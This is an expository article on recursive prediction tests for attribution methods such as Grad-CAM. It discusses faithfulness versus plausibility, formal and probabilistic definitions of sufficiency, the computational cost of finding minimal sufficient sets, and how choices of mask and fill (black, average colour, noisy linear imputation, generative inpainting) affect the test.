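# Recursive prediction tests for attribution methods: measuring whether an explanation is sufficient and robust to context

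## What a recursive prediction test is and what it is meant to show

A recursive prediction test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model's output. An explanation method marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that supposedly led the model to its answer. The tester removes everything else, runs the same model on what is left, and checks whether the answer stays the same and whether the explanation method, when run again, still marks the same parts. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) described the procedure this way in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, though researchers working on text had already been rerunning models on the highlighted words alone for some years.

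The models in question are mostly classifiers, which give an input a score for each of a fixed set of classes ("cat", "dog" and so on) and predict the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its predictions agree with the labels people have given a large set of examples. The trained model works, but training leaves no record of which aspects of a photograph the model responds to.

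An attribution map is an attempt to supply that record for one prediction at a time, by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a region, a word) a score for how much it mattered. For images, the scores are usually displayed as a heat map laid over the photograph. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way of making these maps that is now standard. It starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some visual pattern is present at each location. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would rise if the values in a grid rose, averages this over the grid to get one weight per grid, adds the grids together using those weights, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heat map (14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used), which is then stretched to the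 size of the photograph.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A model's prediction about a photograph is easy to grade because someone has labelled the photograph. Nobody can label an attribution map in the same way, because nobody knows in advance what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

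Researchers therefore use stand-ins, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 images, their Grad-CAM maps had an average rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion results, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for CAM, the method that Grad-CAM generalises, was 0.208. Grad-CAM's agreement with occlusion was still loose, and the correlation does not show which of the two was closer to the truth about the model.

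Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers usually measure plausibility by how well the explanation matches what people think is relevant. Having people outline the part of an image that matters and checking how well the attribution map fits the outline therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

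Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts the forecast for reasons the model didn't use. An obviously implausible explanation would do less harm because the judge would be less likely to believe it.

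Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system to show how an explanation can be useful but wrong about the model. Its heat maps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every map is wrong about what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement and human-made labels should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. Labels reflect people's views of what the model *should* have done, and it should be just as possible to grade explanations of wrong predictions as explanations of right ones.

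The gap also appears in real models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Someone annotating the same pictures might well have marked a uniform or a stethoscope, and the maps would have matched those annotations poorly. But 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network was misclassifying female doctors and male nurses. After the researchers added more of both to the training set, keeping its size the same, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, though the second figure came from a more balanced test set. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the maps correctly showed what the network was using, and that the network was wrong to rely on it.

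Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared eight attribution methods and found that the ones that scored best on plausibility were not the ones that scored best on faithfulness. They used a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They measured plausibility by comparing each method's output with words that people had highlighted. To measure faithfulness, they gave the model translations of the same sentence and checked whether the method marked corresponding words in both languages.

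### Four criteria, and a cat beside a litter box

Lobet and Chiaromonte use "faithfulness" to cover four criteria, abbreviated MARS. An explanation is *meaningful* if it picks out what is relevant to the class, which they measure by comparing the attribution map with a ground-truth map, such as an expert's annotation. It is *aligned* if it directly underlies the prediction, *robust* if it is insensitive to context, and *sufficient* if it is enough to recover the prediction. Meaningfulness in this sense is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which they want to exclude from faithfulness.

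Lobet and Chiaromonte include meaningfulness in faithfulness because they work with networks that build each prediction directly out of the map, and such a network can reach high accuracy with maps that look like noise. Those maps accurately show how the network computes its answer but are useless to a reader. This is a good reason to want meaningful maps but a weaker reason to call them faithful, because a network that has learned the wrong thing ought to get a map that shows the wrong thing. The narrower usage separates faithfulness from plausibility, so such a map can still count as faithful.

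Their running example is a photograph of a cat next to a litter box, which a classifier labels "cat". Four maps of this photograph show how a map can meet one criterion but fail another.

Suppose the map marks only the tail. With everything else blacked out, the model's input is just a thin curved shape, and it may well predict another class. The tail may have contributed to the original score, so the map isn't necessarily false, but it is insufficient because it leaves out whatever else contributed.

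A map that highlights only the cat's head is sufficient if the model predicts "cat" again from the head alone. The map may still be partial, since the model may also have used the body and might predict "cat" even with the head covered. Whether this counts against the map depends on what a highlighted region means. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that it can mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that these features suffice to support it, and that the general demand for faithfulness does not settle which. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a stricter standard than either by requiring a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The head map fails that standard if the body also had a substantial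 influence, but it would still pass a recursive prediction test, which checks whether the highlighted features suffice.

A map that covers the whole cat and leaves the litter box dark may still depend on the box, even though it looks ideal. In a deep image network, each cell of the final grids is computed from a wide area of the photograph, so a high score at the cat's location can depend partly on pixels that belong to the box. If the box is removed and the map is computed again, the highlighting on the cat may fade or move. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such an explanation meaningful but not robust to context, and they expect explanations of this kind to generalise badly. For example, a photograph of the same cat on a sofa might get a quite different map. Visual inspection of the original map cannot reveal the problem, because the map doesn't show which pixels were used to compute its scores.

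The last map marks the litter box but not the cat. Suppose that litter boxes in the training photographs appeared with cats and almost never with dogs, and that the model learned to rely on the box. The map is then faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It is also sufficient, because the model still predicts "cat" when everything except the box is blacked out. However, the map is implausible, and it fails on meaningfulness under MARS. For the same model, a map that marked the cat would look plausible but be misleading. Filtering would tend to expose this, because the filtered photograph would no longer contain the litter box.

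In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) deliberately created a cue much like the litter box. They placed clothing on photographic backgrounds and, in one version of the dataset, added a coloured square in the upper-left corner that corresponded to the correct class in up to 95% of training images. Ordinary training produced models that relied on the square. Attribution maps for those models could score high on tests of fidelity (their word for faithfulness) because they marked the square.

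The researchers also tried training models so that their maps would fall on the clothing. Across the kinds of shortcut they studied, this raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with the shortcut scrambled rose by at most 1.6 points. The training improved the look of the maps much more than it changed what the models relied on.

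### The test in notation

Here *x* is the input, *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction, and *p*(*x*) is the attribution map, which gives each feature of *x* a score between 0 and 1. Multiplying the map and the input feature by feature gives the filtered input, *p*(*x*)\**x*. For example, suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3), where 0 is black. If the map is (1, 1, 0, 0), the filtered input is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), so the marked pixels stay the same and the others turn black. But many maps also contain scores between 0 and 1. With scores of (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0), the same image becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.09, 0), so the filter dims the second pixel, which it was supposed to keep, and leaves a trace of the third, which it was supposed to remove.

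The same model then runs on the filtered input and gives the recursive prediction, *f*(*p*(*x*)\**x*). Applying the same explanation method to the filtered input gives the recursive explanation, *p*(*p*(*x*)\**x*).

Comparing *f*(*x*) with *f*(*p*(*x*)\**x*) tests whether the marked features are sufficient for the prediction. If they are, the model should make the same prediction without the rest of the image, as long as the blacked-out areas do not themselves disrupt it. The head map passes this test, as does the litter-box map in the model that relies on the box, but the tail map fails.

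Comparing *p*(*x*) with *p*(*p*(*x*)\**x*) tests whether the map is robust to context, meaning everything the map leaves unmarked. If the method needed only the marked features to produce its map, it should produce the same map from the filtered input, which keeps those features. This comparison can detect that the map of the cat depended on the litter box, even if the model still predicts "cat" from the cat alone.

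Neither comparison requires an annotator. This is the test's main advantage, because people know little beforehand about what a model relied on. The comparisons also don't measure meaningfulness, which requires comparing *p*(*x*) with an outside standard, such as an outline of the cat. Alignment is established by examining how the model is built and whether it uses the map to make its prediction, which requires no experiment of this kind.

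In their experiments, Lobet and Chiaromonte mostly track the recursive accuracy shift, which is accuracy on the filtered inputs minus accuracy on the originals over a test set. They treat it as an indicator of both sufficiency and robustness. This depends on their architecture, in which the network adds up the map to get the prediction, so a map that changes under filtering should tend to change the prediction too. Even then, a changed prediction is better evidence that the map changed than an unchanged prediction is that the map stayed the same, because two quite different maps can add up to the same class. The link is weaker for Grad-CAM, which computes its map after the network has made the prediction. The prediction can stay the same while the map changes, so testing robustness requires comparing the maps themselves.

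## Deciding what counts as a sufficient explanation

The map of the cat's head passed the recursive test because the model still predicted "cat" when everything else was black. The model might have predicted something else if the unmarked area had contained a garden or a dog. Calling the head sufficient means claiming that the prediction holds when the rest of the photograph changes, and published definitions differ in which changes they cover.

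A model small enough to check by hand makes the difference exact. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1, and it computes *f* = x1 AND (NOT x2 OR x3). In words, the output is 1 if x1 is 1 and, in addition, either x2 is 0 or x3 is 1. The input (1, 1, 1) gets the output 1. Suppose an explanation marks only x1. A *completion* is an input that keeps the marked features at their original values and gives the others any values at all, so x1 has four completions:

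| Completion (x1, x2, x3) | Output | |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | zeros in place of the unmarked features |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | the original input |

If a recursive test replaces the removed features with zeros, the model receives (1, 0, 0) and still outputs 1, so x1 passes. But the output changes on (1, 1, 0), where x1 is also 1.

### Every completion, or most of them

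The strictest definition requires the same prediction for every completion. A set of features that meets it is now usually called a sufficient reason. In the example, x1 alone is not a sufficient reason because the prediction changes at (1, 1, 0). Adding x3 makes the set sufficient, since x2 makes no difference once x1 and x3 are both 1.

An image has far too many completions to test one by one, so trying out fills cannot prove that every completion gives the same prediction. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) instead translates small neural networks into systems of constraints and uses a solver to search for a completion with a different prediction. If the solver proves that none exists, the set of fixed features is a sufficient reason.

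The resulting sets are large. For the networks trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images, the sufficient reasons kept 64% of the pixels on average. None of the sufficient reasons shown for a 1 followed the shape of the digit. The stroke of a 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3, so some of the blank pixels around it have to stay blank to rule out a 3.

A black fill would hide this completely. The digits are light on a black background, so if a map marks exactly the stroke of the 1 and the tester blacks out the rest, the filtered image is identical to the original. The model will make the same prediction, and the map will pass even though its sufficiency hasn't been tested.

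The strict definition is even harder to satisfy for photographs. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, point out that a small patch designed to fool a classifier can often change its answer. A strict sufficient reason for "cat" therefore has to cover much of the picture, even if the cat is small, to leave no room for such a patch. This accurately reflects the classifier's behaviour, but does little to explain why it labelled this photograph a cat.

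They therefore allow exceptions. A set S is sufficient at level δ if

Pr[ *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) given that *z* agrees with *x* on S ] ≥ δ,

where *z* is a random input. If all values of x2 and x3 are equally likely, x1 keeps the output with probability 3/4, so it is sufficient at level 0.7 and insufficient at level 0.95. Setting δ to 1 brings back the strict definition, at least when every completion has some chance of occurring.

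Whether x1 is sufficient now depends on the input distribution as well as the model. If x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 occur together in only 1% of inputs with x1 = 1, then x1 is sufficient at level 0.99. If they occur together in 40% of those inputs, x1 reaches only 0.6 with the same model. The probability therefore means little unless the tester reports where the completions came from.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) is the best-known method built on this idea. An anchor is a rule, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'", under which the model's prediction stays the same with at least a set probability, 0.95 in the paper's examples. To estimate this probability for "This movie is not bad", the method keeps "not" and "bad" fixed and replaces other words with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words of similar meaning more often. It samples until the rule meets the threshold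 with enough statistical confidence. Among the rules that do, it selects for the highest coverage, which is the probability that a rule applies to a random input.

An anchor that is too short can reveal a flaw in a model. One system was shown a photograph of a dog and asked, "What animal is featured in this picture?" It answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured.

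For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some regions of the photograph and laid another picture over the rest. A network still labeled some of the results a beagle with over 90% confidence, including dogs under water and dogs with human bodies. They concede that this distribution is quite unrealistic. The 0.95 therefore applies only to these composites, and the figure for ordinary photographs of beagles could be higher or lower.

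### What a single fill can establish

Lobet and Chiaromonte cite Ignatiev and colleagues, and a later framework by Dasgupta and colleagues, for their criterion of sufficiency. Lobet and Chiaromonte's test is much weaker than the strict definition because it runs the model on only one completion, with every unmarked pixel set to zero.

If the prediction doesn't change, the tester knows of two completions that preserve it, the black one and the original photograph, which preserves it trivially. In the Boolean example, x1 would pass a test on one random completion 75% of the time, and would pass all five of five independent tests about 24% of the time.

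Failure is more informative about strict sufficiency, because a single changed prediction refutes it if black counts as a legitimate value for the missing pixels. A single changed prediction does not refute sufficiency at level 0.95, since the black image may be one of the permitted exceptions. Other fills, which "Building the filtered input" compares, test different completions, but each fill still tests only one.

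Intermediate scores in a graded map dim the marked pixels, so the filtered input does not keep their original values and is not a completion. The definitions above apply to a graded map only after someone chooses a threshold and uses it to divide the features into kept and removed.

### Inputs that share an explanation

All of these definitions start from one input and vary it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) starts from a population of inputs, each with its prediction and explanation, and compares them with one another. Its *consistency* measure is the probability that another input given the same explanation also gets the same prediction. Its *sufficiency* measure is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if the method explained that input differently. In the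 paper's example, a model labels a landscape "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency compares this picture only with others whose explanation is "contains a zebra", while sufficiency compares it with every picture that contains a zebra, including one that the method explained by a baobab tree.

Consistency and sufficiency can differ in the Boolean model. Suppose a method explains (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) by "x1 is 1", and explains (1, 1, 0) by "x2 is 1 and x3 is 0". The first three inputs all have output 1, so the consistency of "x1 is 1" is perfect. But "x1 is 1" is also true of (1, 1, 0), which has output 0, so its sufficiency is 3/4 if all inputs are equally likely.

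Something similar happened with real data. Dasgupta and colleagues generated an anchor for a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The method gave that anchor as the explanation for 2,364 test records, all of which got the same prediction. The anchor's conditions held for 7,438 records, and 7,049 of those (95%) got that prediction.

For a set of marked features, sufficiency in this sense matches the probabilistic definition, with real inputs supplying the completions. It equals what Ribeiro and colleagues call an anchor's precision, if both use the same distribution. Consistency is a different property and is weaker evidence that features suffice. SHAP, a popular method that divides the prediction among the features as scores, has perfect consistency by construction because its scores always add up to the prediction minus a constant. Anyone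 who has the scores can therefore work out the prediction, but the high-scoring features might not produce it on their own.

Both measures also require explanations that recur, because the estimator gives an explanation a score of zero if no other input in the sample matches. When Dasgupta and colleagues tested explanations of a model that classifies film reviews, highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.71 on sufficiency, anchors scored 0.61 and highlighting the first word scored 0.48. Highlighting every word has a true sufficiency of 1, but it scored 0.0 because no two reviews were identical.

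Heat maps have the same problem, since two photographs almost never get the same map. On the census data, the measured consistency of SHAP was 0.02, although the true value was 1. It rose to 0.95 when the researchers coarsened the scores so that more of them matched. Sufficiency also requires a clear rule for when an explanation applies to a new input. *DISCRET* (2024), which uses both measures to evaluate explanations of treatment-effect estimates, reports sufficiency only for methods that output rules.

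The results also vary with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885), so a ranking of methods on one population may not hold for another.

### Minimal sets and redundant evidence

The whole input is always a sufficient explanation, because marking all of it leaves nothing to vary. Sufficiency is therefore informative only when considered together with the explanation's size. A later section covers maps that score well by marking nearly the whole image.

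A sufficient set of features can be small in two senses. It is *subset-minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and *smallest* if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 is 1 or if x2 and x3 are both 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The smallest sufficient reason is x1. The pair x2 and x3 is also a sufficient reason, and it is subset-minimal because neither feature is enough without the other.

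Ignatiev and colleagues find subset-minimal sets by going through the features one at a time and dropping each one if a solver confirms that the remaining features still force the prediction. The result depends on the order. When the procedure went from the top left of a digit to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting far from the centre produced quite different sets for the same images. Each set was a valid minimal sufficient reason, so an attribution map that disagrees with one may match another.

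An input has several such sets whenever the evidence is redundant. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if a string of eight digits contains three zeros in a row. The string 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 has four zeros in a row, at positions 3 to 6. Positions 3, 4 and 5 are a sufficient reason, and so are positions 4, 5 and 6. The same is true of a photograph in which either the cat's head or its body would be enough for the model to recognize a cat.

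One response is to call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) gives a fast way to find all such features for a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of questions about the features. The paper also notes that so many features can be relevant that relevance may not rank them properly.

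### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

In the string of digits, changing either position 4 or position 5 to a 1 leaves no run of three zeros, so the output becomes 0. Changing position 3 alone has no effect on the output, because positions 4 to 6 still hold three zeros. Changing position 6 alone has no effect either, but changing both 3 and 6 makes the output 0. The minimal sets whose alteration can flip the output are therefore {4}, {5} and {3, 6}.

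Researchers call these contrastive reasons. Every sufficient reason must include at least one position from each of them, since otherwise someone could flip the output without changing any position in the sufficient reason. Here, the smallest sets that meet this condition are {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, which are also the two minimal sufficient reasons. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) credits Ignatiev and others with showing that this match holds in general for the strict definitions.

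Position 4 is thus necessary but far from sufficient. The cat's head is sufficient, but it is not necessary if the body alone would also have been enough. Testing this means covering the head and leaving the rest visible, which is a different experiment from a recursive prediction test.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* defines both properties through averages, which suits models with a continuous output. A set of features is sufficient to within ε if holding it fixed and randomising the other features gives an average output within ε of the original output. It is necessary to within ε if randomising the set itself brings the average output to within ε of its level when every feature is random. The paper proposes searching for a small set with a low weighted sum of the two gaps. With equal weights, a combined gap of 0.05 means that neither gap exceeds 0.1. This is a reasonable target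 if one map has to support both claims. When the evidence is redundant, though, the map must cover all the copies, so it will be larger than a map that only has to be sufficient.

### The cost of finding and checking minimal sets

The amount of computation these definitions require depends on the kind of model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles, groups of models that vote. In the table below, "fast" means that the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. The other entries name classes of problems for which no polynomial-time method is known. Finding the smallest set for an ensemble is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete.

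| Model | Check that a set is strictly sufficient | Find the smallest strictly sufficient set | Count the completions that keep the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| One linear model | fast | fast | #P-complete |
| Ensemble of either | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |

These problems become intractable for an ensemble of just two linear models, but remain tractable for an ensemble of a few decision trees. For neural networks, they are already hard with a single model.

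Under the strict definition, a subset-minimal set is much easier to find than the smallest set. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that a simple algorithm quickly finds a subset-minimal set for a decision tree, which is not true of the smallest set. For the digit images, Ignatiev and colleagues needed about 53 seconds per subset-minimal set and found no smallest set within an hour. Subset-minimal sets may be only modestly larger. On records of 16 votes in the US Congress, where Ignatiev and colleagues could compute both, the subset-minimal sets averaged 4.6 votes and the smallest 3.5.

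The shortcut fails under the probabilistic definition because adding a feature can lower the probability. In the first Boolean example, marking x1 alone keeps the output in 3/4 of completions. Marking x2 as well leaves only (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the probability drops to 1/2. Removing features one at a time can therefore stop too early. For example, suppose a model takes two lamps, each red, green or blue with equal probability, and outputs 1 if both are red or neither is. For an input with two red lamps, marking one lamp keeps the output with probability 1/3, and marking none keeps it with probability 5/9. At a threshold of 1/2, the procedure cannot drop either lamp, so it stops with both marked, although the empty set would qualify.

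*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids the difficulty for decision trees by using a modified probability that never falls as the set grows. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that finding even an approximately smallest set is hard for a single tree. For Boolean circuits, Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set substantially closer in size to the smallest than the whole input is.

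The most favourable recent result, from *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), applies to one fixed set of features used for all inputs, not to a set chosen for a single input. The set is scored by the probability of keeping the prediction, averaged over a dataset. This average never falls when the set grows, so removing features one at a time ends in a subset-minimal set. When the dataset supplies the distribution, the procedure runs in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. For a single input, the corresponding problem remains NP-hard. A fixed set makes sense for a table, where a given column always holds the same feature, such as age, but makes little sense for photographs, where a cat can be anywhere in the image.

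Most of this difficulty lies in searching for a sufficient set, which a recursive test doesn't have to do because the attribution method supplies the set and the tester only checks it. The exact probability may be infeasible to compute, but Wäldchen and colleagues note that sampling estimates it well unless the true value is very close to the threshold. If a set kept the prediction in only 97% of completions, the chance that 100 random completions would all keep it is less than 5%. Running an image classifier a hundred more times takes little compute, so computational hardness is a poor reason for testing only one fill.

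### Matching the definition to the claim

The tester should therefore state which inputs the claim covers and choose a definition of sufficiency that covers the same ones. The claim that nothing outside a region could change the prediction covers every completion, so only a proof can support it. To claim that the region usually settles the prediction, the tester has to specify a distribution and a probability and try many fills. If people will use an explanation of one case to predict the model's answer in another, the relevant inputs are the real ones to which the explanation applies, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of sufficiency. A test with a single black fill shows only that the model repeats its prediction when the region appears on black. None of these tests shows that the model needed the region, which would require removing the region and keeping everything else.

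## Building the filtered input

A recursive prediction test runs the model on a filtered image, which the attribution map does not fully specify. The tester must choose how to turn the map's scores into a mask, which determines how much of each pixel to keep, and what to put in place of the removed pixels. Either choice can change the result even if the model and the map stay the same.

### From scores to a mask

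Raw attribution scores have no fixed scale, so the tester first rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Dividing by the highest score in the same image gives every map at least one pixel with a score of 1, even if the method found almost nothing. Lobet and Chiaromonte instead divide by the highest score in their whole test set of 1,000 images. This preserves the difference between strong and weak maps, but one image with an extreme score can push all the other maps towards zero.

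Building the filtered input also requires a rule for negative scores. Lobet and Chiaromonte set negative Grad-CAM scores to zero. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) mostly squared the scores, which ranks strong evidence against a class as high as strong evidence for it.

Suppose a photograph has three pixels on a cat, with brightness 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and one background pixel with brightness 0.9. Their raw scores are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.2. The highest score in the dataset is 4.

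| How the tester builds the mask | Mask | Filtered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the image's maximum | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.45, 0.35, 0.09 |
| Divide by the dataset's maximum | 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.225, 0.175, 0.045 |
| Divide by the image's maximum, cut at 0.4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0 |
| Divide by the dataset's maximum, cut at 0.4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep the top three pixels | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0 |

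Of the two continuous masks, the one based on the dataset's maximum dims the photograph more. It removes at least half the brightness of every cat pixel, including the one with the highest score. Both masks also make the third pixel darker than the second, although it is brighter in the photograph. If the model no longer predicts "cat", the dimming may be the cause.

Thresholding keeps the marked pixels at full brightness, but the result depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In the table, a threshold of 0.4 keeps the whole cat after one kind of rescaling but only one pixel after the other.

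Lobet and Chiaromonte tried both continuous and thresholded maps on ToyShapes, a set of synthetic images in which the model has to detect whether a triangle is present. They chose the threshold that gave the highest detection score, which is the share of triangle pixels the map keeps multiplied by the share of other pixels it removes. A map that keeps 90% of the triangle and removes 80% of the rest scores 0.72. Calculating this score requires knowing where the triangles are, so a test that uses this threshold can no longer be run without annotations. Choosing the threshold this way also favours masks that match the annotation over masks that match what the model used.

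Guessing a threshold can be unfair to some methods. Lobet and Chiaromonte compared Grad-CAM with their own Pointwise-interpretable Networks (PiNets), which predict by adding up the map. The range of thresholds that gave a detection score of at least 0.9 was much narrower for Grad-CAM, so a guessed threshold is more likely to give Grad-CAM a poor mask.

The tester can instead keep a fixed share of every image, so that no method scores better just by marking a larger area. But objects vary in size. If the tester keeps 20% of each photograph, a cat that fills 5% of the frame is kept along with background covering at least 15% of the frame, and a cat that fills half the frame loses at least 60% of its pixels. Repeating the test with several shares shows how much of the image must be kept before the model's prediction recovers.

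### What to put in place of the removed pixels

A black fill assumes that black carries no evidence about the class, but to a convolutional network it is a colour like any other, and the filled area has sharp edges. (Some pipelines subtract the average colour before passing the image to the network, in which case multiplying by zero fills with that average colour instead of black.)

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on them. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on whether the missing patches were random, important or unimportant. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crosswords and cartons. Once a quarter of the image was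 black, the classes it switched to had little to do with the photograph, and a recursive test often removes much more than a quarter.

Filling with the dataset's average colour avoids the extreme value but still leaves flat patches. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to find the pixels filled with a constant value, and it made almost no mistakes. A visible mask can itself reveal the class, as a later section explains.

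A fill that adapts to the image may hide too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared painting every removed segment the same colour with painting each segment its own average colour. The averages hid less from the model, especially when the segments were small, because a small segment is already close to a single colour. Blurring has a similar weakness because it hides the evidence only if the evidence lies in fine detail. A blurred litter box is still a pale rectangle on the floor. If the model relies on the box, a map that marks only the cat could pass the test because of context that the tester meant to remove.

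*Noisy linear imputation*, which Rong and colleagues introduced, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four that touch it at a corner get 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1. If the side neighbours have brightness 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the corner neighbours have the same four values, the estimate is 1.8/6 + 1.8/12 = 0.45.

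If two missing pixels are side by side, each estimate depends on the other. Suppose the known neighbours contribute 0.40 to pixel *a* and 0.30 to pixel *b*. Then

*a* = 0.40 + *b*/6 and *b* = 0.30 + *a*/6,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.46 and *b* ≈ 0.38. A larger hole produces one equation for each missing pixel, and a computer solves them together. This is fast because each equation involves at most nine pixels. The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot learn to recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

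The method assumes that neighbouring pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Rong and colleagues used, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between pixels that touch at a corner. This similarity makes the fill hard to spot, but the fill's effect depends on how the missing pixels are arranged. If they are scattered, the fill nearly restores the original photograph, so even a useless map could pass the test. If only the cat's head remains, the fill takes all its values from the edge of the head and surrounds it with a smear of fur colour.

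A generative model can replace the missing area with something realistic, but it may put back the evidence that the tester removed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, give the example of a model that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. Suppose a map wrongly marks the dog. The tester removes the snow, the generator adds snow again because the image contains a husky, and the model still predicts "husky". If huskies usually do appear in snow, this pass is correct under the probabilistic definition of sufficiency, but it gives no reason to think that the model used the dog.

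Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each model. They search for an image that brings the values entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image provides no evidence for any class. To keep it fairly natural, they fix the strength of its coarse and fine patterns at the average for real images. The fill removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard fills they tested. However, the search constrains only the complete fill image, so the fill might not be neutral when only part of it is used, such as around a cat's head.

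Vision transformers let the tester leave the gap empty. They cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. The network combines the tokens through attention, which can work with any number of them, so the tester can drop the tokens for the removed patches. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer tested this way often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

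Dropping tokens assumes that the network still works with fewer patches than it had in training, and these results support that assumption. But the map has to be reduced to whole patches, so a patch that contains the edge of the cat also includes some background. The positions of the remaining tokens also still reveal the shape of the mask. Convolutional networks can't use this method because they need a complete grid of pixels.

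### Inputs unlike anything in training

Training a network on complete photographs does little to determine its output for a cat's head on a black rectangle. Such an image is an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the training data. If the recursive prediction changes, the map may have left out something necessary for the prediction, or the image may be so strange that the model would have failed with any map. Passing can also be misleading. If black patches make a network more likely to predict "crossword puzzle", a photograph of a crossword may pass no matter what the map marks.

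Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

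A more realistic fill reduces the problem without changing the model. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing pixels, once with the original network and once with networks retrained on the altered images. With a constant fill, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.09 when they removed the least important first. With noisy linear imputation, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Evaluating one method took about 33 seconds without retraining and 3,903 seconds with retraining and a constant fill.

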